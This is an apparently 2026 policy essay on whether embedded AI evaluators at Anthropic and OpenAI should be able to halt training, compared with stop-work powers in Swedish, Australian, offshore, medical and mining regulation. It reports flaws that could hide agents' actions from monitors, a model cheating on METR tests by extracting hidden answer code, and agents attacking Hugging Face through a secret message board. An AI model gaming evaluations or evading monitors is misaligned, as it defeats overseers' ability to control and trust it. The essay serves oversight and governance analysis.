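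NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory dismissed or ignored its auditor, nobody would have a legal claim against the company under the accord. The official whom Trump appoints to oversee it could complain, and a White House complaint might well influence a company that has or wants government contracts. An external auditor would still need authority from a contract or a statute to order anyone to stop work.

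### What evaluators ask for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought embedded evaluators needed in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days after Dario Amodei's essay. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio who signed in a personal capacity. Their five conditions are:

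- Evaluators should be independent of the developer, which rules out ownership by it, significant other business with it and any payment that depends on the findings.
- Developers should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree openly with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions, and should have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board.
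- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to meeting the conditions on access and publication. OpenAI does well on the second condition because it took in four organisations with different specialities. Its committee's direct contact with evaluators partly meets the third, but a list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with candid conversation. Goodfire may also fail to meet the first condition, depending on how much other business it does with OpenAI.

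None of the five conditions gives evaluators the power to require changes or stop work. The signatories want conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced", but enforcing them would secure only the evaluators' access and independence, and the developer could still do what it liked with the findings.

Apollo Research makes a similar argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), with more attention to what happens after a finding. It argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is not enough, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For instance, they can depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

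*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which Apollo Research published the next day, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. They could also fail if evaluators have too little access or too few resources. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and the OpenAI pilot follows that pattern with its four claims.

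This design would suit a stop order fairly well, although Apollo presents it as a way to assess risk. A contract needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, and "the evaluator has falsified this claim" is much clearer than "the evaluator considers training unsafe". If a developer claimed that its monitors covered every internal use of a model, and an evaluator found an unmonitored one, they would have little left to dispute except how serious the gap was. But the developer makes the claims, so it could avoid a stop by claiming less.

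METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. It also outlined a method for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Mother Jones reports that researchers using this method would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. The reported requests concern what METR can learn and publish, and do not include a power to stop work.

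Evaluators have plausible reasons for leaving out the power to stop work. They need an invitation to get inside, and a developer is less likely to invite somebody who can halt an expensive training run. Staff might also become more guarded around evaluators with that power. Some evaluators may not want the responsibility, since a group that can stop a run will get some of the blame if it lets one continue and something goes wrong.

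### What the findings changed

The best-documented embedded evaluation is a pilot at OpenAI that began on 21 July, the day the company announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

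The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Besides the flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors, they found one that might have let OpenAI's Codex agents, which write and run code, bypass security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had a right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had taken out. Some delay was reasonable, to give OpenAI time to fix the flaws. But the company restarted halted training twice, in August and October, before outsiders who might have objected knew what the evaluators had found.

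OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The claim covers only production safeguards, so flaws elsewhere may remain unpatched. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system while the researchers worked, so it might have found some of the flaws without them. Still, it credited their findings with helping to strengthen its safeguards.

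Even so, this is good evidence that developers act on evaluators' findings, at least when the problem is a security hole with a technical fix. OpenAI already had good reason to fix these holes. The evidence would be stronger if it included a finding that was expensive to act on, such as one that required delaying a release by two months.

METR had reported a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two outsiders found weaknesses in the monitoring within three weeks. This is a reason to give outside evaluators access whether or not they have the authority to stop work. It should also worry anyone who would rely on a developer's own assurance that its monitoring is ready for work to restart.

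Evaluators have also reviewed the methods behind a developer's own safety tests. In 2025 METR made recommendations on the experiments OpenAI used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. That October it published a summary of its advice and OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing both comes close to a "comply or explain" rule, since readers can see where a developer did not take the advice. Once a model's weights have been released for download, though, a recommendation to run another test loses most of its value.

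Since GPT-4, OpenAI has had outsiders test early checkpoints of its models before release. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could work autonomously for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. These tests supplement the company's own assessments under its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still decides what the results mean for a release.

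Outside reviews at Anthropic have focused on the company's risk reports on its models. SecureBio published a pilot review of the report before August's, and Anthropic has brought SecureBio back to examine the next one. This suggests that Anthropic found the review worthwhile, but it is not evidence that the company changed a safeguard in response.

METR's reviews show more of the evidence behind them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators read a draft of an internal review and five passages it had redacted from the public version of its February report, and it answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on material that readers could not see. An outsider can learn a lot from a review like this about whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound. But the reviewers were assessing an argument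 that the company had already made, and they could at most persuade it to make a different one next time.

Findings can also lead to change through public pressure. Boise State Public Radio credits outside evaluators with making people more aware of AI's risks, and cites a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. Some researchers responded to that concern by calling for regulation. This pressure may eventually change the law, but it is far too slow to affect a training run that finishes in three weeks.

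Even with greater powers, evaluators may be unable to understand what they see in time. OpenAI at first gave the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack only two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that good methods for overseeing large groups of agents did not yet exist. An evaluator with a day to decide whether to halt such a run would have to rely on the same kind of analysis, with less time to check it.

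## Reviewers in other fields who can halt work

Swedish law lets a safety representative, who is an ordinary employee in a workplace such as a paper mill or a school, order dangerous work to stop. The work stays stopped until the employer fixes the problem or a government agency rules. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has this power. Australian law is similar to Sweden's. American rules give stop-work authority to everybody on an offshore oil platform, and American ethics boards can suspend medical research. In some other trades, work needs a certificate that a private reviewer can refuse, though no reviewer gives orders.

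### Swedish safety representatives

Chapter 6, section 7 of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) lets a safety representative suspend a task that involves "immediate and serious danger" to an employee's life or health. She must first ask the employer to remove the danger, and can suspend the task only if the employer doesn't do so immediately. The suspension lasts until the Swedish Work Environment Authority decides the matter. She may also stop an employee from working alone when safety requires it, and may stop work that the authority has already prohibited.

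Every workplace with at least five regular employees must have a representative. A local union with a collective agreement chooses her, or the employees do if there is none. The employer has no say in the choice, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. The representative has a right to the documents and information she needs. She must not improperly disclose trade secrets, but if a union appointed her, she may consult an expert at its central organisation, who must then keep the same secrets.

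If a Swedish workplace has no safety committee, a union branch with a member there can appoint a regional safety representative who does not work for the employer. Unions reported about 1,550 of these representatives for 2022, according to the Work Environment Authority's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (Arbetsmiljöverket, 2024). They are probably the closest existing counterpart to an embedded evaluator with stop-work authority, since they come from outside, can demand information and can halt a task.

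Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains what happens after a representative orders work to stop. Suppose she finds a lathe running without its guard. She tells the employer that she has suspended the work and records her reasons in writing. If the employer agrees that the danger is immediate and serious, it fixes the lathe, preferably with her help, and work resumes when she agrees that it is safe. Neither has to contact Arbetsmiljöverket.

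If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace on the same or the following day and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or allows it to resume immediately. Both sides can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks. An employee's mistaken order therefore usually delays work by a day or two, which presumably makes it easier to trust an employee with the power.

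A union's stop form can cover many details that a drafter might forget. Pappers' *Blankett skyddsombudsstopp* (2024), the form used by the Swedish paper workers' union, has space for the hour the stop begins, proposed remedies, and management's view of the danger. It states that the stop lasts until the employer has carried out the remedies or the authority has decided, and that the stop applies even if the employer does the job himself.

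The order is hard to ignore when the authority backs it. If the authority prohibits the work, it can attach a financial penalty to the prohibition and have the equipment sealed.

The representative does not have to pay for the employer's losses, even if the stop was unnecessary. *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide from Sweden's main trade union confederation, LO, cites a 2001 Labour Court decision for the rule that she also isn't liable if she fails to stop work she should have stopped. The employer may not obstruct her or give her worse conditions because of her role, and owes her compensation if it does. An AI evaluator with the same protection from liability would at least not owe damages for letting a training run continue.

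### How often the Swedish power is used

Employers asked Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, to rule on 112 stops by safety representatives in 2025, up from 76 in 2024 and 90 in 2023, according to its annual report. It 2021 and 2022 they disputed 103 each year, and 30 of the 2021 cases concerned covid-19. Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, so employers dispute roughly one stop per thousand representatives in a typical year.

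These figures leave out stops that the employer accepted, because nobody has to report those. The true number of stops is higher, possibly much higher.

The authority carried out 51 inspections in response to disputed stops in 2025. In many of the other cases, it got the two sides to find a solution themselves and made no decision. It also decided some cases from documents and telephone calls. The published figures cover cases and inspections, but not how many stops the authority upheld. The share upheld would be hard to interpret because cases that settle probably differ from those that don't.

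Still, 112 disputes a year is not many for a whole country. If representatives were using the power carelessly, or as a bargaining tool in pay disputes, employers would have good reason to call the authority, which is easy and usually brings an answer within a day or so. Representatives can also let work continue and ask the authority to intervene, which is slower. They did so 469 times in 2025, about four times as often as employers disputed a stop.

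The low number is weaker evidence that representatives stop work whenever they should. Arbetsmiljöverket commissioned focus groups on why people decline the role. Participants from LO's unions mentioned fear of falling out with managers and colleagues, and said that others may see representatives as troublemakers. People in insecure jobs worried about keeping them. The focus groups were about recruitment rather than stops, but someone who is nervous about taking the role might also hesitate to shut down a production line, even with legal protection.

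### Australian representatives and offshore crews

Every Australian state and territory except Victoria bases its workplace safety law on a model text. Section 85 of Tasmania's version, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2012*, lets a health and safety representative direct workers to stop if she has a "reasonable concern" that they face a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. An Australian representative whose concern is reasonable but mistaken still meets this test, whereas the Swedish test, as worded, requires actual danger. She must consult the business before directing workers to stop, unless the risk is too urgent.

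The workers in her group elect the representative, who must complete approved training before she can use the power (Unions Tasmania, *Right to cease or refuse unsafe work*). In Queensland she must give the direction in a written notice (WorkSafe Queensland, *Ceasing unsafe work*). Section 85 sets no time limit. Anyone involved can ask the regulator to send an inspector to help resolve the issue, but her direction does not depend on a ruling by the next day. The law forbids retaliation against her and protects her from personal liability for what she does in good faith.

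The direction goes to the workers, which is enough to stop work on a building site. An AI training run continues without anyone at a keyboard, so staff who obeyed an order to stop working would leave it running unsupervised. A stop order for AI would have to require the developer to halt the computation.

Australian law also gives outsiders a role, but a weaker one. Under Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), a union official with a permit may enter a workplace to look into safety, and the employer may not refuse or delay entry without a reasonable excuse. But the official must not intentionally and unreasonably disrupt the work, and may use what they learn only for limited purposes, such as preventing a serious risk to somebody's health. Unlike the workers' elected representative, the official can't stop work and can only look, ask and report. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI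 are in much the same position.

The visitor does have one advantage over AI evaluators because he is harder to remove. A business that wants to remove him must apply to an outside authority and prove one of four grounds, such as improper conduct, and he gets 21 days to answer. An AI developer that no longer wants an evaluator can usually decline to renew the agreement.

The broadest group with stop-work authority is on American oil and gas platforms. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers in 2010, the Interior Department required offshore operators to give this authority to everyone on board. The rule, section 250.1930 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, appears in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* (SEMS is the operator's safety management system and SWA is stop-work authority). All personnel must be able to stop work "without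 fear of reprisal" when there is imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately.

The environmental part is unusual because most workplace stops protect the people doing the work, while an oil spill mainly harms people and wildlife elsewhere. Similarly, the agents in July harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's tests.

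Offshore work can restart soon after someone stops it. Under the rules on FindLaw's page of the same title, work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed. The operator chooses that person, who must record the decision in writing. A deckhand can stop a lift at once, and a manager can restart it ten minutes later. This probably works well for a hazard they can both inspect, such as a frayed cable. The same rule would add little at an AI developer, where staff can already pause a run and the dispute is usually about whether to resume it. For example, it would not have prevented OpenAI's restart in early July.

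### Ethics boards and trial monitors

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) approve research on human subjects. Under 45 CFR 46.113, an IRB may suspend or terminate its approval if researchers depart from the board's requirements or if the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. This rule covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a parallel rule for trials of drugs and devices. Researchers must stop when an IRB suspends its approval, because the research may not continue without it.

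The board must state its reasons and report the suspension promptly to the researcher, the institution and the responsible federal agency, though section 46.113 sets no time limit. University officials can reject a study the board has approved, but they can't override its rejection of one. A researcher who disagrees with a suspension has to persuade the board to reverse it. The section gives board members no special protection. Most of them come from the institution whose work they review, although at least one must have no tie to it beyond serving on the board.

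The two triggers require the board to prove very different things. Unexpected harm means that somebody may already have been hurt. But if researchers change a dose without permission, the board can act by comparing the research with the approved plan, without predicting what the new dose will do. An AI evaluator could likewise point to a broken commitment, such as a promise to monitor every action, without forecasting a disaster.

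Large drug trials often also have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts that sees the results as they accumulate, including which patients received the drug. The people running the trial usually do not see this information. The committee knows more than the ethics board but has less power, because it can only recommend that the trial stop. The sponsor, generally the drug company, makes the decision.

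Sponsors have good reasons to follow a monitoring committee's advice. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it, against 51 in the comparison group, and advised Pfizer to stop the trial. Pfizer promptly did so and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

This is probably the best case for leaving AI evaluators as advisers. They too see material that almost nobody else can see, and a company may find it very hard to ignore a serious warning from them. But Pfizer faced a count of deaths from a randomised trial, and an evaluator who tells OpenAI that a training run looks dangerous will seldom have evidence that clear. Pfizer also had reason to follow the committee's advice because, if it had carried on, ethics boards could have withdrawn their approval and the FDA could have halted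 the trial.

### How a required approval stops work

A reviewer can halt work by withholding a required approval, without ordering anyone to stop. The work stops because a regulator, insurer, lender or stock exchange insists on the approval document, and the company can't proceed without that body. This requires a rule that makes the activity depend on the document, a reviewer who can withhold it, and somebody who will enforce the rule when the document is missing.

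The clearest legal example is the notified body in European medical device regulation, usually a private company that a national authority has designated to certify devices. Manufacturers of most higher-risk devices need a certificate from one. Article 56 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and does not fix the problem by a deadline. The manufacturer then can't lawfully put new devices covered by that certificate on the market. Its factory may keep running, and a suspension does not by itself remove devices that hospitals have already bought.

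A reviewer can only refuse approval over problems it is able to see. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected it regularly but missed the fraud because the company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered it in 2010. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. OpenAI's list of approved interviewees could similarly keep problems hidden from an AI reviewer.

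Private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, set technical rules for ships and survey them. A ship that loses its class will usually lose its insurance too, and governments often rely on the same societies to issue required safety certificates. If the owner misses the deadline for a major survey, the ship's class can be suspended automatically under the society's rules. Nobody has to decide to confront the owner, and the owner has a reason not to delay.

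Shipowners pay the classification societies and can move to another one, so a strict society may lose business. To address this, the main societies have agreed that a new society must obtain the ship's records from the old one, and that the owner must deal with overdue repairs before the new society accepts the ship. AI evaluators have no comparable arrangement. If one evaluator refused a developer an approval it needed, the developer could go to another evaluator, who might not know about the refusal.

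A marine warranty surveyor approves a single risky operation, such as towing an oil rig or lifting a platform onto its legs. The owner's insurance covers the operation only if the surveyor approves it. The surveyor checks the engineering and the weather forecast, often attends in person, and issues a certificate shortly before the operation starts. If the surveyor refuses because the forecast is bad, the owner may still be legally free to go ahead. But few owners will risk a rig worth hundreds of millions of dollars without insurance, and their lenders and customers probably wouldn't let them. The surveyor can stop the operation only because the owner needs insurance. A company rich enough to bear the loss itself, or one that did not expect to pay for the damage it caused, could ignore the surveyor.

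A financial auditor's refusal can badly hurt a company without halting its work. American listed companies must file audited accounts every year, and loan agreements often require them too. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as the auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, because it was unwilling to be associated with accounts prepared by the company's management. The shares fell by about a third in a day. Super Micro kept selling servers, but it could not file its annual report on time and risked being delisted from Nasdaq until it found another auditor and filed in February 2025.

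The refusal put Super Micro's listing at risk because an exchange can suspend a listing, but no exchange or lender could shut the factory. Withholding an approval stops only what the enforcing party controls. If customers were the only ones who required an AI evaluator's certificate, the evaluator could block sales but not the internal use that caused the trouble in July.

### Public inspectors and bank examiners

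Government inspectors' powers differ considerably between industries, even within one country. Under section 107 of the US Mine Act, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except the people needed to deal with it. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it. The order lasts until the inspector finds that the danger is over. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent federal commission to review the order, but the miners stay out in the meantime. The Supreme Court has upheld similar emergency orders in surface mining.

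An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which covers most other American workplaces, can't halt work herself as a mine inspector can. If she finds an imminent danger, she tells the employer and the workers and recommends that the Labor Department ask a federal court for an order. The court can act quickly, but an order issued without hearing the employer lasts no more than five days. Employers often fix the problem before the department goes to court. An employer who refuses can lawfully continue the work until a judge intervenes, unless another order already forbids it. The mine inspector's method is clearly better when the danger may cause harm within hours.

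Dario Amodei chose bank examiners as the precedent for embedded evaluators. Some examiners work year-round at the largest American banks, where they review records, question staff and tell management what to correct. Their agency holds the power to give orders, which Julie Andersen Hill found missing from Amodei's plan. If a bank does not correct a serious problem, the agency can start proceedings for a cease-and-desist order, which normally involve a hearing. In urgent cases it can issue a temporary order that binds the bank on receipt. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside.

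Most supervision never reaches that stage, because a bank that receives a finding from its examiner knows what the agency could do next and has a strong reason to cooperate. An evaluator at Anthropic can deliver the same finding, but without an agency to enforce it.

Examiners may still not get prompt results. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The examiners had access and the Federal Reserve had ample legal power, but Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, concluded that supervisors had not acted with enough force or speed. Amodei's comparison is a good model for getting reviewers inside a company, but bank supervision is too slow a model for stopping something that could go wrong within days.

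### What the binding powers have in common

The table compares the people who can themselves impose a duty to stop work. It leaves out monitoring committees, workplace inspectors and bank examiners, who need someone else to issue a binding order.

| Who can stop work | Trigger | Duration | Who reviews the stop | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swedish safety representative** | Immediate and serious danger that the employer does not remedy at once | Until she agrees that the work is safe, or the authority decides | Work Environment Authority, then a court | No liability for losses; compensation for retaliation |
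| **Australian safety representative** | Reasonable concern about a serious and imminent risk | No fixed limit | An inspector can help resolve the dispute | No liability if in good faith; ban on retaliation |
| **Anyone on a US offshore platform** | Imminent risk to people or the environment | Until the operator's designated person finds the danger gone | The same person | Operator must rule out reprisals |
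| **US ethics board** | Breach of its requirements, or unexpected serious harm | Until the board restores approval | The board itself | None in section 46.113 |
| **US mine inspector** | Danger likely to kill or injure before it can be fixed | Until the inspector finds the danger over | Federal commission, then a court | Acts as a government official |

All of these powers are narrow. A Swedish safety representative can stop a task and an ethics board can stop a study, but neither can close the company. Construction and procurement contracts often allow wider suspensions because the customer is halting its own project. A narrow order does less harm when it is wrong, so people are more willing to give it and less inclined to fight it.

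Every trigger in the table except the ethics board's is some form of serious, imminent danger. None of them covers a risk that might appear in a year. The holder usually doesn't have to prove the danger in court before stopping work, but must be able to describe it specifically to someone who will come and check.

In most of these cases, a stop order enforces a duty that existed before the order. Swedish employers must keep their workplaces safe whether or not a representative complains, and researchers must follow the plan that their board approved. An AI evaluator with stop-work authority but no agreed safety duties to enforce would have to set the standard while applying it.

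The offshore rule is the weakest of the five because the company decides when to restart work. Ethics boards and mine inspectors make that decision themselves, and in Sweden the authority rules when a representative and an employer can't agree.

### Where AI differs

Mine inspectors enforce detailed rules on gas, ventilation and roof supports, developed over decades of accidents. Nobody has settled what share of an AI agent's actions may go unmonitored, or how often a model may misreport its work before training has to stop. Two competent evaluators could read the same logs and disagree, with no rule to settle the matter. This is a serious problem if the trigger for stopping work is based on danger, but a smaller one if it is based on the developer's own commitments. Ethics boards take the second approach with research that nobody has done before.

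The harm may also be invisible to an inspector. Arbetsmiljöverket describes visits in 2025 that found lathes and pillar drills without guards, and it immediately prohibited their use. A missing guard is easy to see, but the weights of a model that has learned to hide its errors look like those of any other model, and the model may behave well while it is being evaluated.

But the most common reasons for disputed stops in Sweden are the threat of violence and poor indoor environments, rather than hazards like a missing guard. The sectors with the most disputes are health and social care, education, and transport. A teacher's representative who stops work because a pupil may attack somebody is predicting behaviour, and the inspector who arrives the next day can't see an attack that hasn't happened.

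The authority's approach to this kind of risk might carry over to AI. In its inspections of violence in schools, it visited 1,523 schools and demanded changes from 75 percent of the employers. Inspectors checked whether each school had assessed the risk, written security procedures that suited the place, prepared support for staff and dealt properly with earlier incidents. They could check all of this without predicting what any pupil would do. An AI evaluator could similarly check whether the monitors were running, whether staff had answered the alarms and whether anyone had investigated the last escape. A developer could still pass every check with a dangerous model, just as a school with excellent procedures can suffer an attack.

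The shortage of reviewers may be harder to get around. Besides its 96,000 representatives, Sweden has roughly 260 full-time-equivalent inspectors, based on the authority's 2025 inspection figures. The inspectors can usually reach a disputed stop within a day and understand what they find. The world has a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, and developers already employ or pay some of the people best able to judge a dispute. Three researchers needed six days at OpenAI to investigate the July attack after it was over. If one of them had ordered a training run to stop, a second team would have needed much of the same time and access to decide whether she was right. A mistaken stop that would delay a Swedish employer by a day or two could easily delay an AI developer by a week or more.

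## When a stop is justified, and who should decide

A reviewer with stop-work authority would sometimes halt safe work and sometimes let dangerous work continue. How often she made each mistake would depend partly on her tests and partly on what triggers a stop order.

### Rules and judgements

The trigger for a stop can be a rule or the reviewer's judgement. Under a rule, she may stop work when a specified event occurs, such as a model failing a named test, or the developer refusing promised access or omitting an agreed safeguard. If the trigger is her judgement, she may stop work when she believes the work poses a serious and imminent danger, whatever the cause.

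It is easier to prove that a rule was broken than that a danger exists. For example, a reviewer can show that monitoring software misses 2 percent of agents' actions without knowing what those actions were.

Refusal of access is also easy to prove. Treating it as grounds for a stop protects the other rules, because a developer could otherwise avoid failing a test by withholding the model. But reviewers can lose access for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password, so the developer should probably get a day to restore it before the reviewer can stop work.

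A named test is harder to write. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, described one approach before February 2025 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wanted to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold for a dangerous capability. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommended a safety margin below each threshold to allow for uncertain measurements. Google already had a similar margin. In 2025 it reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and it sped up its work on safeguards before any model reached the critical level. Passing an early warning threshold seems a better reason to run another test than to order a halt.

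Rules also cover only the dangers that their drafters thought of. Few people writing a contract in the spring of 2026 would have listed a secret message board for 1,200 agents. Developers' own safety commitments are an obvious source of rules, but Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the first version of a product, released early and improved as problems appear. He thought this approach was the best hope of managing risk fast enough, and accepted that the commitments would often be vague and poorly justified. A reviewer who enforced one to the letter might therefore be enforcing wording that the company already planned to change.

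### A borderline finding

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how a rule and a judgement can give different results on the same evidence. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

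METR (2026) got three results, depending on how it scored the cheating. Its standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave about 11 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Suppose a contract had allowed METR to stop the release of any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. (METR has no such contract, and the threshold is invented.) Even with a numerical threshold, whether the rule applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how the model was scored. If the contract specified METR's standard method, METR could not have stopped the release. But cheating lowers a model's score under that method, so a capable model could stay below the threshold by cheating more.

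METR instead judged from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had also caught and reported the model's cheating and concealment, which somewhat reassured METR because a company that notices these would probably notice worse behavior.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but fifteen days later GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not show that METR was wrong, since METR was assessing the risk of a catastrophe and a different model did most of the damage. Still, a cruder rule might have worked better. If a record rate of cheating had required OpenAI to check its sandboxes before running more hacking tests, somebody might have found the message board, though that rule is much easier to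 think of now than it was in June.

A contract could use rules for short halts and keep judgement for dangers that no rule anticipated. The drafters would still have to decide what happens when a reviewer finds a weak safety argument but no danger. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR had not shown that the conclusion was wrong. A finding like this would stop the work if the developer had to justify continuing, but not if the reviewer had to show a danger.

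*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay hostile to evaluators, puts the burden of proof entirely on developers. It objects that evaluators let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. It argues that a research programme should be interrupted if experts reasonably disagree about whether it is about to cause human extinction. Experts already disagree about this, so the standard would probably halt all frontier training today. That may be a good argument for a moratorium, but a reviewer could not use the standard to distinguish one training run from another.

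### Weighing danger against delay

A simple way to set the standard of proof is to compare the expected benefit of a stop with its cost. A stop is worth ordering when

probability that the danger is real × harm that the stop would avert > cost of the delay.

A stop leaves chips idle, loses sales and makes the public wait for a useful model, and these losses are the same whether or not the danger is real. Harm counts in favor of a stop only if the stop would prevent it. OpenAI's two-day halt in early July prevented very little harm, because the agents were soon back on the internet.

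In a hypothetical case, a halt costs $5 million a day and the suspected danger, if real, would do $400 million of harm. A 30-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worth ordering only if the danger is at least 37.5 percent likely to be real. A three-day halt costs $15 million, so the danger need only be 3.75 percent likely. The reviewer can therefore order a short halt on much weaker evidence than a long one.

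This calculation is less helpful when the possible harm is very large. Dario Amodei feared damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the harm were $200 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify 40 days of delay at $5 million a day, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance would justify four. No evaluator can currently tell those two probabilities apart. The rule is therefore more useful to people drafting triggers, who have months to debate the numbers, than to a reviewer who must decide within hours.

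### Why the first hold should be short

Even a fairly good test will produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. The numbers in this example are invented too. Suppose that 2 percent of reviews concern work that is really dangerous. A quick test raises an alarm in 80 percent of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 5 percent of the safe ones. After an alarm, a different team runs an independent second test, which detects 90 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases. In 1,000 reviews, the results would look like this:

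| | Dangerous work | Safe work | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All reviews** | 20 | 980 | – |
| **Quick test raises an alarm** | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| **Second test agrees** | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |

A reviewer who conducted 50 reviews would encounter about one real danger. If she stopped work at every alarm from the quick test, she would order about 2.5 false stops. The second test removes 90% of the false alarms but wrongly clears 1.6 of the 16 dangers that the quick test caught.

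The costs from the earlier example show what to do with these alarms. Assume that a full repair takes 30 days and that the second test takes three. The reviewer could order a 30-day stop at every alarm, or she could order a three-day hold and extend it by 27 days only if the second test agrees. Over 1,000 reviews, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Days of halted work | Cost of delay | Harm averted | Net benefit |
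|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30-day stop at every alarm** | 1,950 | $9.75 billion | $6.40 billion | −$3.35 billion |
| **Three-day hold, then 27 days if confirmed** | 716 | $3.58 billion | $5.76 billion | +$2.18 billion |

Ordering the full thirty-day stop at every alarm is worse than never stopping anything. A three-day hold makes the same quick test worth using, because most false alarms then delay work by three days instead of thirty. This supports a first hold that is easy to order and lapses quickly, with a stricter test for extending it.

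With these numbers, however, the net benefit disappears if the second test takes longer than about twelve and a half days. UK AISI already escalates its testing in a similar way, starting with automated tests and moving to more intensive ones if the results are worrying. It wrote that automated tests take a few days, tests with more human effort take one to two weeks, and the most thorough take several weeks. A second test that settled the matter might therefore not fit into a short hold.

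The 75 percent figure also holds only if the two tests err independently. If both teams read the same faulty logs, the second would tend to repeat the first team's error, and in the worst case its agreement would leave the figure at the original 25 percent. The second team therefore needs its own method and preferably its own access.

### What evaluators think of their tests

The real rates of detection and false alarms are unknown. Evaluators can count the dangers they find, but they rarely learn how many they missed. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in 2026 that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce also said it was hard to know at any given time whether the evaluations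 were sufficient, but he counted their results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

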